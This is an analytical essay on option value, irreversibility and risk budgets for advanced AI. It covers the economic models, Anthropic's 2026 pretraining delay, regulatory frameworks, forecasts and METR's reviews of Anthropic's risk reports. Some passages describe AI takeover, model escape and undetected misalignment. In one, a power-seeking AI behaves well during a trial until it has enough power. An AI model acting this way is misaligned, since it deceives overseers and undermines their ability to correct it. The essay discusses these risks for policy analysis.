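Suppose the government could undo a bad handover, with a total loss of 20 instead of 200. Acting at once would then yield 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76. Waiting would still yield 70, so acting at once is now the better choice, even though the system is no more trustworthy than before.

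The example gives a way to measure irreversibility. A government that already knew whether the system was trustworthy could expect 80 units. Deciding too early loses 40 of those units if the handover is irreversible, since it yields only 40, but loses only 4 if the handover is reversible, since it yields 76.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares two ways economists measure the value of waiting. *Quasi-option value* is what the knowledge gained by waiting is worth to someone who is going to wait anyway. For a government, waiting a year is worth 70 with that knowledge and 30 without it, so the knowledge adds 40. The other measure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, compares being able to wait with having to decide now or never. By that measure, the option is worth 70 − 40 = 30, which is lower because it subtracts the 10 lost through delay.

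With these payoffs, the government should wait for the tests if the probability that the system is trustworthy is between 10 and 95 percent. Above 95 percent, the tests cost more than the mistakes they prevent. Below 10 percent, the government should refuse without testing.

If a plan to reverse the handover succeeds with probability *r*, and failure means losing the full 200, acting at once yields 40 + 36*r*, which is more than 70 only if *r* is above about 83 percent. A hostile system might resist the reversal, so an off switch that nobody has tried is a poor reason to skip the tests.

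A government could also hand over part of its authority. Let *x*₁ be the share it hands over now and *x*₂ the total share it has handed over after learning more. If it can't take authority back, *x*₂ must be at least as large as *x*₁, so a smaller first step leaves more choices for later. The *irreversibility effect* holds if a decision-maker who expects to learn more takes a first step at least as flexible as the one they would otherwise take.

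*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) credits the 1974 papers with establishing the irreversibility effect for all-or-nothing choices. Later economists suggested that the effect often fails when people can choose how much to commit. One disputed case is a firm that buys machines before it knows its product's price and hires workers afterward. The 2002 paper argues that the effect holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

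### Lost flexibility and the loss of something unique

Sunstein notes that some permanent losses hardly matter, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth. He thinks people who worry about irreversible environmental harm usually mean either that it takes away flexibility or that it destroys something unique.

Option value measures lost flexibility and can justify spending more on precautions. Sunstein thinks it fits climate change best, since cutting emissions early makes it easier to respond if the damage proves severe. The loss of a species is different because people don't value tigers the way they value money, and nothing else could take their place. Similarly, an artificial watercourse might not replace a wild river for someone who valued the river's history.

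Losing something unique can matter even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose people already knew exactly how much they would ever value a redwood forest. Logging it would destroy no option value, because no discovery could change their decision about whether to log it, but they would still lose something irreplaceable.

Human extinction would be a loss in both senses. It would remove every choice people might have made later and destroy a species and its cultures. A replacement civilization with equally good lives might make up for all the lost welfare without replacing what was unique about humanity. Sunstein warns, however, that "unique" doesn't mean "infinitely valuable". People take some precautions to protect their children, for example, but not every possible one.

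The option account also has trouble with losses that people already understand. The citizens of a cruel dictatorship don't need more research to know that they want to remove it. Counting their inability to do so as a lost option would make "option value" little more than another name for the whole expected loss. The account is most helpful when people can't yet tell what they will want, as with a permanent law that protects all humans but not digital minds, which nobody has created yet.

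The loss of expected value already includes lost option value. The 40 units in the example are the difference between two expected values. A correct estimate of the future's value accounts for people's ability to change course, so adding the 40 units again would count the same loss twice.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite advice, mainly because their assumptions about how people learn differ. In the first, from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society learns about a new technology's risks over time and adoption may be hard to scale back, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up later.

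In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. They link damage to productivity because many experts fear that misuse or loss of control would do more harm with more capable AI. Similarly, in the handover example, doubling both the benefit and the possible loss raises the value of knowing whether the system is trustworthy from 40 units to 80.

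Acemoglu and Lensman don't expect companies to choose the right pace by themselves, since a company may profit from harm that others suffer. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. According to Quartz, they tentatively suggest that a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors could work best.

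Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that the conclusion changes if regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Delay then postpones this knowledge as well as the benefits, which is generally a reason to adopt AI faster. Gans adds that the case for faster adoption is even stronger if people can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

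The handover example can show how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose the government could also hand over a tenth of its authority, learn from the result, and then decide about the rest. It would risk only a tenth of the loss, but would give up 9 units by postponing the other nine-tenths.

| Policy | Nobody can undo a handover | A handover can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over everything at once | 40 | 76 |
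| Wait, learn from tests, then decide | 70 | 70 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then hand over everything | 30 | 66 |
| Hand over a tenth, learn from use, then decide | 67 | about 71 |

If people can learn by waiting and can't undo a handover, waiting is best, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. If they can learn only from use and can undo a handover, acting at once is best, as Gans's argument would suggest. If they can learn only from use but can't undo a handover, the small trial is better than either extreme. Gans (2024) proposes something similar in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. He accepts that the effects of AI may be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

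However, a small trial might mislead the government. Misinformation does much the same damage whether or not regulators are watching, but an AI system that wanted more power could behave well until it had enough. The government would then trust the system because of the trial and give it more power. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for harms that become visible early and that society can survive, and much weaker for an AI takeover.

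Neither model establishes how reversible AI adoption is. Early adoption could be an easily reversed experiment even if long dependence on AI later made reversal impossible.

### Whether anyone would use the option

Options are worth little if people will never have a good reason to use them or won't act on that reason. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that waiting has no benefit if further information can't resolve our ignorance. In its example, a year of waiting without learning costs a government 10 units and leaves it facing the same gamble.

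Tests are also rarely perfect. Suppose they always approve trustworthy systems but catch only a fraction *d* of untrustworthy ones. Waiting then yields 30 + 40*d*, which is better than acting at once only if *d* is more than a quarter.

The value of waiting also depends on whether the government acts on the test results. If the tests catch 60 percent of untrustworthy systems and ministers act on 60 percent of the warnings, the government avoids only 36 percent of the bad handovers. Waiting then yields about 44 units, barely more than the 40 from acting at once.

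Sunstein describes a similar problem in American environmental law, which requires officials to study the likely effects of a project before they approve it. In a 1989 case, Judge Stephen Breyer explained why a late study can be useless even if officials still have the power to cancel the project. He suspected an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". An AI company that has spent billions of dollars on a model might be just as reluctant to abandon it after a bad test result. The option to stop would then lose much of its value before anyone had formally given it up.

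People can also lose an option they still want to use, for example if AI systems enforce a constitution that nobody can amend. Voters who discovered a mistake in it could not correct it. In the opposite case, voters keep every legal power but believe whatever their AI advisers tell them. Under the option account, both are losses because later knowledge cannot improve the decision.

### Whether survival keeps options open

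One argument for preventing human extinction is that survivors can decide later, when they know more, whether to settle space and what to do there. If humanity dies out, nobody can reconsider. So survival would be valuable even to someone unsure whether the future would be good.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider the option value argument weak, although they favor reducing extinction risk for other reasons. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, which quotes them, concentrates on *s-risks*, the risks of astronomical suffering. If humanity is on course to cause such suffering, something has probably gone wrong with the people or institutions in charge, so they are unlikely to notice the mistake and correct it. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy thesis,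 agrees that the argument is weak.

Suppose a good future is worth 100 units, a bad one −150, and a society that recognizes a bad plan and abandons it in time gets zero. Suppose also that future societies are equally likely to be wise or reckless.

| | Chance of a bad plan | Chance of abandoning a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wise society | 5% | 90% |
| Reckless society | 55% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 50% |

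The ability to abandon a bad plan is worth 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 150 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.1 × 150 = 7.5 units. Multiplying the averages gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 150 = 22.5 units, three times the correct figure, because most bad plans come from reckless societies, which rarely abandon them.

This is a good objection to using option value as a general argument for survival, but it doesn't show that survival is bad. In this example, the future is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 units on average without the ability to change course, and the option raises that to 32.5. Someone who expects worse futures or gives more weight to suffering could get a negative total. Critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's overall conclusion argue that it depends on contestable ethical premises and optimistic predictions about future civilizations.

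Both sides could agree that survival is worth more if the survivors are likely to choose well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* explicitly rejects increasing the risk of extinction and recommends putting some effort into improving the future that survivors would have. In the example, raising a reckless society's chance of abandoning a bad plan from 10 to 50 percent would add 16.5 units, more than twice what the option was worth before.

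The same objection applies after a collapse, since a society that rebuilt its technology but had worse values would be less likely to abandon a bad plan.

### When keeping options open is a mistake

Some options are dangerous to keep, and Sunstein calls the benefit of giving them up "precommitment value". He gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. A constitution that prevents a government from silencing its critics works similarly.

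Suppose every government keeps the legal power to make an irreversible handover to an untested AI system, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that one of them will do so in a panic. Over 50 years, the chance of this happening is about 40 percent. A law requiring several years of testing before any handover would remove one choice but protect many others. Whether a society has kept its options open therefore depends on which choices it has kept and who can make them, not on how many there are.

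A precommitment can itself lock in a mistake, so a rule that requires tests before a handover is safer in this respect than a permanent ban.

Waiting can close options too. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes misses the only chance to act. If an AI system is delayed, patients may die of diseases it could have helped cure. Sunstein argues that, in climate policy, avoiding one irreversible harm can cause another. Using less fossil fuel might mean relying more on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks, and nobody can recover the money spent on new power stations.

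The usual worry among AI developers is that a less careful rival will act first. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this with an 80 percent chance of success if a careful company moves quickly and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. With the payoffs from the handover example, a rival's handover would have an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If the rival acts during the year of tests with probability *k*, waiting has an expected value of 70 − 100*k*, which is better than acting at once only if *k* is below 30 percent.

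The same calculation shows why a company might want everyone to wait but refuse to wait alone. If the rival also agreed to test its system, *k* would drop to zero and waiting would be worth 70 again. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" but that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow all developers together. Governments would have to create these tools before they needed them, just as an investor has to buy the land before the price of gold rises.

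### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, unilaterally delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

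As in the handover example, training a powerful model before securing it risks an irreversible loss, because nobody can retrieve stolen weights from everyone who has copied them. Securing the model first uses up part of the company's lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is much smaller if we measure it by when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that stopping the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic stopped one training run but not the research that will make later runs more effective.

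Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

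The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument concerns Fisher's second condition, that time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty. Gould and Bostock reply that his current proposals would not provide that much time.

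Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is using the time gained by its training delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have paused anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and the delay made little difference. After an earlier slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls and needed to use the extra time to add them.

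Gaining even a few days could be worthwhile if the loss is small enough. In the handover example, each additional percentage point in the chance of catching and stopping an untrustworthy system is worth 0.4 units, so a delay that loses 0.2 units breaks even if it raises that chance by half a point. Nobody has published an estimate of how much Anthropic's six weeks will raise the chance, so we can't tell from the figure of two to three days whether the delay was worthwhile.

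Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating an international slowdown. Part of the disagreement with Amodei is about how long the option to stop will last. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for clear danger to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. A developer that plans to stop later should therefore try stopping now, while failing to stop would still be harmless.

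## What each account charges to a risk budget

Suppose a regulator gives an AI developer a risk budget of 0.10 percent for the coming year. Independent assessors estimate that the developer's programme has a 0.02 percent chance of causing human extinction, a 0.5 percent chance of causing a worldwide collapse, a 0.05 percent chance of disempowering humanity, and a 0.2 percent chance of locking in a mediocre constitution for a world government. With these invented figures, the same programme can be within its budget or well over it, depending on which outcomes the regulator counts as unrecoverable.

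### An invented ledger

A regulator who follows the event account has a list of the kinds of outcome that count as irreversible, and charges the full probability of each to the budget. Extinction and disempowerment are on the list. Collapse isn't, because past societies have rebuilt, and neither is the constitution, because people can usually amend constitutions. The total charge is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 percent, so the developer is within its budget.

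Under the capacity account, the regulator multiplies the probability of each outcome by the chance that people would never recover from it. That chance is 100 percent for extinction, 4 percent for collapse, 90 percent for disempowerment and 10 percent for the constitution. The figure for the constitution is low, even though this lock-in is almost certain to last, because recovery here means reaching lasting safety and a fairly good future, which people could still do while living under it. The total charge is 0.105 percent, slightly over the budget.

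Under the option account, the regulator charges the share of the future's expected value that is lost when people lose choices. Collapse now uses more of the budget, because even a society that rebuilds may have fewer resources or worse institutions to choose among. If the rebuilt future is worth 5 percent less, a collapse has a 4 percent chance of losing everything and a 96 percent chance of losing 5 percent, for an expected loss of 8.8 percent. The constitution has a 10 percent chance of ruining the future completely, and otherwise the future is worth about 22 percent less because nobody can correct the constitution's flaws, for an expected loss of 30 percent. The total charge is 0.169 percent.

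| Outcome | Probability | Event account | Capacity account | Option account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.02% | 0.020% | 0.020% | 0.020% |
| Collapse | 0.50% | 0 | 0.020% | 0.044% |
| Disempowerment | 0.05% | 0.050% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| Mediocre constitution | 0.20% | 0 | 0.020% | 0.060% |
| **Total charge** | | **0.070%** | **0.105%** | **0.169%** |

The event total is the chance that a listed event happens, the capacity total is the chance of a loss without recovery, and the option total is an expected loss of value. A larger total doesn't make the option account stricter, because a regulator who adopted it could raise the limit to 0.2 percent.

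The developer's priorities depend on which account it uses, whatever the limit. Under the event account, it has no reason to spend anything on helping survivors rebuild. Under the capacity account, raising the survivors' chance of recovery from 96 to 97 percent would lower the total to exactly 0.10 percent. Under the option account, the constitution is the largest entry, but preventing it entirely would still leave a total of 0.109 percent.

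The event account is also very sensitive to which events are on its list. If the regulator added collapse, the charge would rise from 0.07 to 0.57 percent. The option account depends more on judgments about value. The ledger counts permanent disempowerment as a total loss. If disempowerment destroyed only 54 percent of expected value, as in the earlier example of an AI-controlled future, its entry would fall from 0.045 to about 0.024 percent and the total to about 0.148 percent. The capacity charge would stay the same, because people would have lost their influence however well the AI systems used it.

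### When a fallback system disappears

Halfway through the year, electricity companies retire the manual controls that would let them run their grids without AI. This hurts nobody and doesn't make a collapse more likely, but it would make it harder for survivors to restore power. The assessors therefore raise their estimate of the chance that a collapse would be permanent from 4 to 12 percent.

The charge stays at 0.07 percent under the event account, but rises to 0.145 percent under the capacity account and 0.207 percent under the option account. The increase is slightly smaller under the option account because the cases that have become final would already have lost 5 percent of their value.

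A regulator using either of the last two accounts would notice the change while the companies could still reinstall the controls, but one using the event account would have no reason to act until after a collapse, when it might be too late.

It is less clear who should be charged for the increase. The developer didn't retire the controls, and if four other developers had equally dangerous programmes, each of their capacity charges would also rise by 0.04 percentage points. The regulator could instead require the electricity companies to keep the controls and let the developers share the cost. Each developer would have good reason to pay, since losing the controls would use up 40 percent of its annual risk budget.

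### Why irreversible risk accumulates

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that has started to lift. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse to take that risk even once. A driver who took it on every trip would have a better than even chance of a fatal crash within 69 trips.

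The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström points out that applying this figure separately to every new model would be a mistake. If each release had a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which drops below half at the 35th release.

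Even with a much lower limit of 0.10 percent per release, five developers each releasing four models a year would create a combined risk of nearly 2 percent a year, and a catastrophe would become more likely than not in the 35th year. If the same releases risked only disasters that the world could repair in five years, there would be one about every 50 years, and people would spend roughly a tenth of their time rebuilding. That share would stay constant over the centuries. If the disasters were irreversible, the chance of still having a good future would be less than 1 in 1,000 after 350 years.

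People can also compensate for a recoverable loss. A company that floods a city can pay the residents out of later profits, and a growing economy can replace the buildings. After extinction there would be no profits and nobody to compensate. Survivors of a permanent collapse might receive some help, but it would not restore the future they had lost.

One objection to keeping a running total is that someone who survives a round of Russian roulette still has the rest of their life ahead of them, so it may seem odd to count that round against them. Adding up the risk of each round can also overstate the total. Six rounds with a six-chamber revolver would use up 100 percent of a budget, but a player who spins the cylinder each time has a 33 percent chance of surviving all six.

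Adding small risks together introduces little error. Ten risks of 0.1 percent add up to 1 percent, while the exact figure is 0.996 percent. Anyone choosing a policy in advance should count all the rounds it allows, because a player who resets the budget after every round will keep playing. This is true even though past rounds don't make the next one more dangerous. A regulator who renews a budget of 0.10 percent every year has therefore set no limit on the total risk. To keep the total below 1 percent forever, the annual budgets would have to shrink, for example by starting at 0.5 percent and halving every year.

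A developer may be able to offset some risk before a catastrophe happens. Aaronson accepts a 2 percent risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. If AI reduced the risk from those dangers from 10 to 5 percent and added 2 percent of its own, humanity would be safer overall. A regulator could give developers credit for such benefits, but the benefits are at least as hard to estimate as the risks, and every developer would want to claim them.

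### Why recoverable mass death needs its own limit

Suppose a programme's only danger is a pandemic that would kill a billion people, with a 98 percent chance that civilization would recover. Under the capacity account, the developer could run a 5 percent risk of this pandemic, because that would use 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 percent, exactly its budget. The expected death toll would be 50 million. Under the event account, if pandemics were not on the list, the risk would use none of the budget, however likely the pandemic was.

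The ledger has the same problem. If a collapse killed half of the world's 8 billion people, a 0.5 percent chance of collapse would mean 20 million expected deaths. The 0.02 percent chance of extinction adds only 1.6 million. None of the accounts charges the risk budget for these deaths as such. The deaths would be permanent even if civilization recovered, so a regulator needs a separate limit on expected deaths.

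Combining the two limits would require deciding how many present deaths equal the loss of the future. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but the expected loss rises to 10 billion lives if the calculation includes Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people. On that scale, a disaster that killed a billion people but left the future intact would count for one ten-millionth as much as extinction. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people but now considers it an impractical detour, since AI might kill the people alive today. He is also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

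With separate limits, the regulator doesn't need an exchange rate, because a developer would have to meet both.

### Laws that count damage and rules that weigh reversibility

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophe by the amount of damage. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the law's definition of a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, adds that the incident must be of a specified type, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

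Investigators can count deaths and add up repair bills, so this definition is fairly easy to apply after an incident. But it treats a chemical attack that kills 60 people and a pandemic that ends civilization as the same type of risk. It also leaves out permanent losses that involve no deaths or property damage, such as a bloodless takeover, and those that don't come from a single incident, such as gradual disempowerment. Goodwin notes that the law excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it might not cover a lock-in that the government carried out legally.

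Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets out what the European Commission must consider before adding a new use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. One criterion is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider whether the people affected depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out, the scale of the possible harm, and the benefits of the system. The Act gives no formula for combining these factors.

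The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which are not legally binding, ask companies to judge how severe a harm is by its scale, its scope and whether it can be remedied. If a company cannot deal with every harm at once, it should start with the most severe ones and those that could no longer be remedied if it waited. This second group could include slow catastrophes that are close to their point of no return.

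Both sets of rules were written mainly with harm to individuals in mind. Someone can appeal if an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan, but nobody can reverse a death. By this standard, every death in a pandemic is irreversible, even if civilization recovers completely. The rules therefore support a separate limit on mass death, but they give a regulator little help in deciding how much a 4 percent chance that civilization never recovers should count against the risk budget.

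A regulator could use a damage threshold like California's to decide when a developer must report an incident, and a reversibility test to decide which programmes need approval before they start. The reversibility test would have to consider whole societies as well as individuals, because a change that harms nobody today can still leave a society unable to correct a later mistake.

### The outcome behind a forecast

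Paul Christiano's 2023 post *My views on "doom"* shows how much a forecast can change with the outcome it describes. Christiano gave a 22 percent probability of an AI takeover. He gave a 20 percent probability that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete, and a 46 percent probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within the same ten years.

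Takeover and mass death have similar probabilities but are different outcomes. Christiano attributed 11 points of the 20 percent for mass death to a takeover and 9 to other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 11 points are half of his 22 percent probability of a takeover, so he thought many takeovers would leave most people alive. The 46 percent is the sum of the 22 for takeover, the 9 for mass death from other causes, and 15 for mistakes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

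A regulator who counted only mass death would therefore use this forecast's 20 percent figure, while one who counted every irreversible failure would use 46 percent. The larger figure includes all the mass deaths from other causes, some of which might be recoverable disasters. If civilization had a 90 percent chance of recovering from them, their contribution would drop from 9 percentage points to 0.9, and the total would be about 38 percent.

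Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too precisely, saying he might give 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent another. But even the lowest of these estimates is 200 times the budget in the ledger. If the risk is that high, the programme is far over its limit under any of the accounts. The choice of account affects whether the programme exceeds its limit only when the risk is close to that limit.

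### Whether the probabilities are reliable enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to using a risk budget at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that none works for existential risk from AI.

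Nothing like an AI-caused extinction has ever happened, so forecasters can't estimate the risk from past cases, as car insurers do. They also have no theory of how people will develop and govern AI comparable to the well-tested theory astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids, so they have to use their own judgment. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38 percent.

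A 12 percent risk spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100 is about 0.16 percent a year, and a 0.25 percent risk is about 0.003 percent a year. Experts from the same group would therefore disagree about whether the world's AI developers together were exceeding an annual limit of 0.10 percent.

A forecaster's record doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good except that they never give an event a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the perfect forecaster was better. Someone could therefore greatly overestimate the probability of rare disasters for a whole career without anybody finding out.

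They also argue on political grounds that governments owe people an explanation for restricting their freedom, and that "a forecaster guessed 1 percent" is a poor one. They recommend policies that would make sense over a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

The objection is a good reason not to treat 0.105 percent as a failure and 0.099 percent as a pass. If every probability in the ledger could be ten times too high or too low, the capacity total could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.05 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for their formula, and say that anyone who does must specify the catastrophe, the setting where people use the AI, the period, and the evidence behind each probability.

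But regulators still face the uncertainty if they refuse to use numbers. A reader of the essay replies that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or that restrictions would increase the risk. Allowing a programme to continue implies that its risk is acceptable, whether or not anybody writes down a figure.

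Some comparisons are also more reliable than the totals. Retiring the manual controls triples the chance that a collapse would be final, so it triples the capacity charge for collapse however likely a collapse is. If the probability of a collapse were 0.05 percent instead of 0.5, the entry would rise from 0.002 to 0.006 percent and the total from 0.087 to 0.091, still within the budget. A regulator unsure of that probability would therefore know that the change made things worse, but not whether it broke the limit. Keeping the controls is also the type of policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because the controls would be useful in an ordinary power failure.

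Another reader of the essay points out that a risk estimate depends on its baseline, meaning the precautions it assumes people will take. The chance that a large asteroid will kill everyone is lower if we assume that people would deflect it, but they would still have to do so. Likewise, an assessor could give a programme a low risk by assuming that the regulator will step in if anything goes wrong. If the regulator then relied on that estimate and did nothing, the estimate would be too low. Assessors should therefore state which precautions each charge assumes and who is responsible for them.

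Häggström would require developers to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but a record of safe releases could not provide the proof. A developer would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the risk per release was below 0.1 percent. If the risk were 0.1 percent, there would be a 95 percent chance of a catastrophe before the developer reached that number. Developers must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as what a model can do and how well the safeguards work.

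### The incentive to promise recovery

A developer that exceeds its budget under the capacity account can reduce the risk of a catastrophe or, more easily, argue that people would recover from one. If the developer in the ledger persuaded the regulator that civilization had a 99 percent chance of recovering from a collapse, rather than 96 percent, its charge for collapse would fall from 0.02 to 0.005 percent. That would bring its total to 0.09 percent, within the budget, without making anyone safer.

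Such a claim is especially hard to check because outsiders can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but not whether the world would rebuild after a pandemic. If the developer is wrong, it will find out only after a catastrophe, when a fine would be of little use.

The other accounts have similar weaknesses. Under the event account, a developer might describe a possible takeover as a temporary loss of control to keep it off the list. Under the option account, the developer could argue that humanity's future was already bleak, or that AI successors would make good use of the future. Both arguments would reduce the counted loss, and both depend on philosophical questions that no inspector can settle.

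The regulator could respond by assuming low recoverability unless there is good evidence for more. Suppose it capped recoverability from a collapse at 90 percent until somebody had tested the necessary backups. The charge for collapse would be 0.05 percent and the total 0.135 percent. The developer could then lower its charge by paying for exercises in which grids, hospitals and water systems run without AI. These exercises could reveal backups that don't work, though they would not show that civilization could recover from a global collapse.

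Independent assessors would also help, as long as the developer can't choose them or withhold information they need. They should estimate the chance of catastrophe separately from the chance of recovery. Otherwise a developer could make a dangerous programme look acceptable by being optimistic about recovery.

### What a reviewer can certify

Current assessments are far from providing a numerical risk budget. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes between reversible and irreversible threats that could arise from the company's own use of its models, but it rates risks in words. For both kinds of threat, it concludes that catastrophic harm from the types of misalignment it considers is "likely to be mitigated". That might be precise enough for a reversible threat, but for an irreversible one, a regulator would need to know whether "likely" means 70 percent or 99.99 percent.

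The report also calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere. If a model did, the report calls it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose these phrases mean 2 percent and 60 percent. The chance of having such a model and failing to contain it would then be 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent. If one in ten of these failures led to a catastrophe, the risk would be 0.08 percent, but if half of them did, it would be 0.4 percent. The report's wording is therefore compatible with a risk within the budget and with a risk four times the budget.

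*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation of the 186-page report, lists three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. It says the list isn't exhaustive. A risk budget based on these categories would have no separate entry for people using obedient AI systems to lock in bad institutions.

METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident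 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's review. Still, reviewers who see only the developer's account can judge whether its argument is convincing, but they can't easily discover evidence it left out.

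METR's other reviews reached similarly limited conclusions. An Anthropic report from February 2026 argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had much more access by November, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

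Giving reviewers more access doesn't always give everyone else more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have produced an agreed number.

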